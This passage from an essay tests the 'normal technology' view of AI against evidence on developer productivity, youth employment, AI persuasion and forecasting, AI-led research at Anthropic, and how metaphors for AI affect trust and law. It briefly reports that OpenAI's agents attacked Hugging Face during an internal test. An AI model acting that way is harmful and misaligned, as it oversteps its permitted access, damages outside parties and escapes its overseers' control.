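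Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to identify when each developer adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They also repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI, to check that developers don't simply adopt new tools when they are about to be busy.

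Developers record their work in batches called commits. The first tools, which suggested the next few lines of code, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer took the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended took it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and this human effort. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra review, as left shoes are without right ones, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. With equal weights on the two, which is a simplification, a stage's output *Y* depends on code *X* and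 human effort *H* as follows, with all three starting at 1:

1/*Y*³ = ½ (1/*X*³ + 1/*H*³).

If AI raises *X* to 2.8, a 180% increase, and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. These numbers illustrate the mechanism that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But the limit depends on people continuing to do the reviewing. If AI also doubled the amount reviewers could get through, *Y* would rise to 2.27. The 30% increase in releases is therefore a poor guide to what will happen if developers come to trust AI reviewers.

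Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps are bad or people need time to find them. Much commercial software never appears in these marketplaces, so companies may have benefited in ways this part of the study can't measure.

Surveys of managers show a similar pattern outside software. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%. The survey question doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the same firms could be earning far more from AI than before.

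The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, published a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% of their firms used some form of AI, but 89% said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, though 60% expected no effect. The survey ended in January 2026, before most of that year's agents were released.

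So far, the forecast of slow economic effects has held up well. The evidence against it is that the effects on programmers grew with each generation of tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models don't remove the obstacles to diffusion, but in software better models seem to have removed some.

### Young workers

The two surveys of employers do not show AI already replacing people on a large scale. More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had had no effect on employment over the past three years. Among the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs programme that used AI, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added jobs.

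Averages could hide losses in a small group. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs was 19% below that of their peers. One plausible reason is that beginners mostly do well-defined tasks that a model can also do, while older colleagues rely more on experience that nobody has written down.

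A rival explanation is that the timing is a coincidence. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. Those companies employ many people in jobs exposed to AI, and a firm that stops hiring mainly hurts people looking for their first job.

If interest rates caused the gap, it should shrink as hiring recovers, and it should be small in exposed jobs outside the technology industry, such as customer service. If AI caused it, the gap should persist between exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm, and grow as models improve. AI is probably part of the cause, but the 19% figure doesn't measure its share.

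Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more jobs will consist of controlling AI. None of these surveys measures that directly, but the GitHub results fit the prediction fairly well, since the work that delays releases is largely checking what AI has written.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far. Volunteers in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

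Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
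|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth or so from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in these experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

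This doesn't meet the essay's condition about self-interest. Someone who changes their mind about a policy after a 14-minute chat has little to lose. Donors do give up money, but many of them already approve of the cause, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor raised to an earlier donation test. To refute the prediction as worded, researchers would have to show that AI is better than a skilled person at getting people to do something that harms them, and few ethics committees would allow such a study.

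The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for tasks like chess, where a computer's speed is decisive. They thought persuasion was different, but in written conversation it turned out to be somewhat similar. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

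A defender could reply that the AI was therefore only faster at arguing, not better. That may be right, but a campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down. The essay also allowed its human experts simple automated tools, whereas the debaters wrote their messages unaided. Software that found facts for them would probably help, but if it also wrote the messages, the experiment would no longer be comparing people with AI.

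### Forecasting

The other prediction about superhuman skill was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs seasonal tournaments called cups, in which entrants estimate the probability of events weeks or months ahead. The Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes a *Time* report that an AI was among the top ten in the summer 2025 cup. In 2026 an AI system won a cup for the first time.

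Winning a tournament is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because luck strongly affects the ranking. Suppose 50 unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% every time, and a slightly worse one says 60%. The worse forecaster will still get the better Brier score about 22% of the time, whenever 32 or fewer of the events happen. With hundreds of entrants, a good forecaster who gets lucky will often beat the best one. A top-ten finish followed by a win is harder to attribute to luck, but the way to separate skill from luck is to compare average scores over many tournaments.

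The essay's prediction was also about teams of trained people, especially those with simple tools. A rank in a cup that anyone can enter doesn't show whether the winner would beat such a team, or by how much. The prediction therefore hasn't been refuted, though it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

How far AI could surpass people at forecasting depends partly on the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts predicting a sports match, where chance decides much of the result, with predicting whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone with a deep understanding of AI and economics might be able to answer the second question with near certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy is based on events such as elections, where it is more plausible than for long-range questions about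 technology.

### AI that speeds up AI research

These forecasts assume that AI reaches the economy through products, users and organizations, each with its own delays. AI research could avoid most of those delays because the company that builds a model also uses it. The company doesn't have to find customers or wait for a regulator, and its staff understand the model's weaknesses better than outside users do. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as the lab adds agents whose only objective is to make themselves smarter.

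Whether this would lead to runaway progress depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of research, but each doubling takes *k* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and *k* is 1.5, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months. Even an endless series of these doublings would take only four years, so something else, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the process. If *k* is 3, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. It is hard to measure *k* from past progress because labs were also hiring people and buying chips.

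Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from pasting in code snippets from a chatbot to using agents that write entire files. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software. In September the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't easily check either figure, and a company that sells AI has reason to want them high.

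Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, which is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Under the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead 50% of the work to double the speed. The results from GitHub suggest that the 80% figure for code is an even worse guide to speed.

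Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which does not look like the "gradual increase" that Narayanan and Kapoor forecast. Another rise of that size would take it past 50%. But they said only that gradual automation was more likely than a sudden moment of self-improvement, and no such moment has happened. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that people were still in the loop, though design cycles were getting shorter.

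The remaining work may also be harder to automate. Models do poorly at designing evaluations and at open-ended research, which suggests they still lack the judgement such work requires. If people still have to supply that judgement, it will limit AI research as review limits software releases. But labs, unlike most hospitals and ministries, have a way to train models on part of that judgement, because they can measure whether a new model is better than the last one.

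## How the images affect trust and policy

Users, schools and governments have to decide how far to trust AI before they know how quickly it will change the economy. Many skeptics choose deflationary words partly to influence those decisions. Researchers have tested how people respond to different descriptions of AI, and the results pose problems for both sides of the argument.

### The purpose of plain words

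In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) give two main reasons for not describing AI as if it were a person. People who read that a system "understands" or "reasons" may trust it more than they should. Also, a sentence such as "ChatGPT helps the students" leaves out the people who built the software, sold it or decided to use it.

The first worry dates back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they had to prove. He suggested they name it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood anything.

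Bender and Inie also object to everyday wording such as saying that someone "asks" a chatbot a question or that a chatbot "lies", because both verbs imply that the chatbot can communicate. They want people to discuss what a system is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", which raises the question of who is using it and for what.

This advice suits software that works as intended, but it fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because the attack served no purpose that anyone at OpenAI had chosen. A reporter should name OpenAI, but readers also need to know what the agents did next, and that is hard to explain without verbs like "tried" and "looked for".

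The parrot metaphor doesn't quite meet Bender's own standard. In the interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she said the metaphor was better drawn from the verb "to parrot" than from the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. One interviewer worried that the image suggests software has something like a parrot's awareness of the world. Bender also conceded that many people don't know what "stochastic" means.

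Kelsey Piper thinks such phrases do harm. In The Argument, she calls the claim that AI only parrots text or predicts words "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely false but consistently misleading. She argues that the claim leaves out post-training and reassures readers who ought to be thinking about what AI might do to jobs or whether it will stay under control. She adds that people who oppose AI also need to understand it to oppose it better.

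Piper recommends expecting Claude to do what "a very smart, very motivated human would do" on most computer tasks. This advice is useful for programming, but it can also mislead. One of her readers asked whether she would give Claude a credit card and let it book her flights.

Both arguments depend on how readers react. Bender and Inie expect human-like wording to increase trust, while Piper expects mechanical wording to lower people's expectations too far.

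### Experiments with labels and descriptions

Bender and Inie had already helped to test the claim about trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, including two legal advisers and two personal assistants, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one in human-like terms and one in plain terms. Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs, with a randomly chosen product in each pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. Some participants said which product they would trust for their own use, some said which would give its users better output, and some answered both questions.

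Participants chose the product with the human-like description for their own use 2,544 times and the plainly described one 2,441 times, or 51% to 49%. If we treat the choices as independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no effect and rules out a large average effect. Answers to the question about output split almost the same way.

Preferences for some systems differed from the average. People tended to prefer the human-like description of a personal assistant, for example, but in the first round they preferred the plain description of military drones. With so many comparisons, a few such differences would appear by chance. The drone result did not recur in the second round, which used a different kind of human-like language.

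The plain descriptions also misled some people. One participant trusted an email assistant "more than any AI" because its description mentioned "automatic pattern matching". Another preferred a legal program because they believed it didn't use neural networks, which the researchers had called "weighted networks".

The study is limited because participants had to choose one product even if they distrusted both, as many said they did, and they never saw any output. People might respond differently after months of conversation with a real chatbot. Still, the result goes against what one would expect from Bender and Inie's argument, and their 2026 article doesn't discuss it.

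Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, changed only the name of a system. In their first study, 397 people each rated one of ten terms. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as more competent than "sophisticated statistical model" or "decision support system". Bender and Inie cite a finding like this as a reason to avoid the term "AI".

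But the terms affected trust differently from competence. In the second study, 622 people read about a manager or an automated system that either assigned maintenance work or evaluated employees' phone calls with customers. Overall, people trusted the system more when it was called an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". The effect depended on the task, since "sophisticated statistical model" received the most favourable ratings for evaluating employees and the least favourable for assigning work. Renaming an AI system to make people more cautious could therefore make them less cautious.

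The first study is also relevant to Piper's concern. Participants judged whether a system could do thirteen tasks better than a person, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The label made no significant difference to their answers, which suggests that a modest name doesn't lower expectations much. However, Langer and colleagues think the comparison with people may have weakened the effect, because participants may have thought of the system only as "not a human" whichever term they saw.

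No known experiment tests the words "parrot" or "autocomplete" themselves. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They made three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, following Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The machine video explained how a model generates text, so it was fairly close to an autocomplete explanation.

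In the first study, with 470 people, the companion video led viewers to credit models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The machine and tool videos did not change those beliefs but did affect trust and general feelings about models. In a second study, with 604 people, the machine video made viewers less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This result is the best evidence for Bender and Inie's position, and suggests that a few minutes of explanation may help people more than changing the label.

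None of these experiments tests Piper's claim directly. Researchers could test it by telling half of a group that chatbots are autocomplete, asking everyone to predict which tasks an agent will complete, and comparing the predictions with what the agent does. The existing experiments also don't show whether human-like language makes people blame companies less, which is the other half of Bender and Inie's argument.

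### The public's own metaphors

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected 11,790 usable answers in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, and grouped most of the answers under 20 metaphors. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%, while only 57 people compared AI to a thief.

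To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". They scored warmth and competence by how close each answer was in meaning to words people associate with those qualities. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common and comparisons to computers and search engines less common, the opposite of what skeptics would have wanted if they were trying to make the public think of AI as a machine.

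The scoring is rough. When one participant described "a computer predicting the next word" with no understanding, the software rated the description as warm but incompetent. It gave the same rating to "It grinds my gears".

In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, people whose metaphors for AI were warmer, more competent or more human-like tended to trust it more. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI together explained 12% of the differences in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. But people may choose friendlier metaphors because they already trust AI. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, so more human-like metaphors don't always mean more trust. The researchers recommend "tool" as a more accurate image than "genie" or "god". The survey ended before reasoning models and agents were widely available, so it can't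 show what people think of them.

### One school and four images

Suppose pupils at a secondary school send a homework chatbot 2,000 questions a week during a one-term trial, and teachers who check a sample estimate that 5% of the answers are wrong, or about 100 a week. The school's response may depend on which image of AI the staff have in mind.

| Image | What the school might do | What the school might overlook |
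|---|---|---|
| Stochastic parrot | Reject the chatbot, because nobody answers for what it produces, and send pupils to teachers and the library | The 1,900 correct answers, some of them for pupils with nobody to ask in the evening |
| Autocomplete | Allow it for routine exercises, and have teachers check its answers to unusual questions | It may be able to do whole assignments, so homework marks no longer show what a pupil can do |
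| Blurry JPEG | Connect it to the textbooks, and warn pupils about quotations and local history | Pupils may learn little from copying an answer, even a correct one |
| Normal technology | Start with one year group, keep the chatbot away from pupils' records, and train the teachers | Pupils with chatbots on their phones don't have to wait for the trial to finish |

Suppose a new version gives only ten wrong answers a week. Staff who think of the chatbot as autocomplete or a blurry JPEG should worry less. Those who think of it as a parrot have no reason to change their minds, because there is still nobody accountable for the answers. Those who think of it as normal technology would probably extend the trial if the teachers had found a good use for it.

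An error rate can also leave out harm from answers that are marked correct. When a journalist praised Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, as safe, Bender asked whom it was safe for. She gives the example of a Google search for "When did people come to America?", which once brought up the date of the first European colony. The same question about "humans" brought up a date tens of thousands of years earlier. A teacher checking dates might mark the first answer correct, but an Indigenous child could conclude from it that her ancestors weren't people.

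Bender also rejects the argument that a chatbot is better than nothing. A teacher who says "I don't know" and then helps the class look for the answer shows pupils how to learn. This is a good argument against replacing teachers, but it is weaker for a pupil stuck at home at nine in the evening.

Her comments on machine translation suggest a more practical approach. She thinks people can test a translation program on the languages and documents they care about, but nobody can test what Gebru calls an "everything machine". The school could test the chatbot on one use, such as fractions for twelve-year-olds. It should also try its take-home assignments on the chatbot, since Piper is right that staff who expect feeble answers may not think to check.

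### How images enter rules

Legislators and judges face similar choices on a larger scale. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, including all four deflationary images in some form. He classes the parrot and autocomplete as descriptions of how AI works, and the JPEG and "just technology" as descriptions of how people relate to it. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains that Maas wants policymakers to choose such terms carefully because the choice could shape AI policy.

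Analogies can affect which technologies a country develops. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Official philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to see computers as tools for thinking. According to Maas, this shifted research away from human-like machines and toward managing large, complex systems. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987. A deflationary image can have large effects when a state enforces it, but we can learn little from this case about its effects in open debate.

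Analogies also affect which risks a law covers. If legislators think of AI as a product, they may rely on product safety rules, which Maas says fail to address risks during development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so rules that apply only once a product is on sale would not have covered the attack.

These effects are easy to exaggerate. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime presented as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a virus were more likely to favour public-health measures, but most people in both groups recommended more law and order.

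Courts may be more susceptible to these images, because judges often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. In American lawsuits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the software a "collage" tool that stores compressed copies of its training data. Critics replied that it was more like an art inspector who measures pictures without keeping them. The companies look like copyists if the software is a collage tool, but training might not infringe copyright if it is more like an inspector. Judges in Munich later faced much the same choice and likened Suno's model to a JPEG.

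Legislators can try to avoid metaphors by defining AI in a law, but the definition then determines which systems the law covers. STOA (2021), which advises the European Parliament on technology, warned that "AI" can refer to almost anything from thermostats to "terminators". It added that using one word for such different things can make people seem to disagree more than they do.
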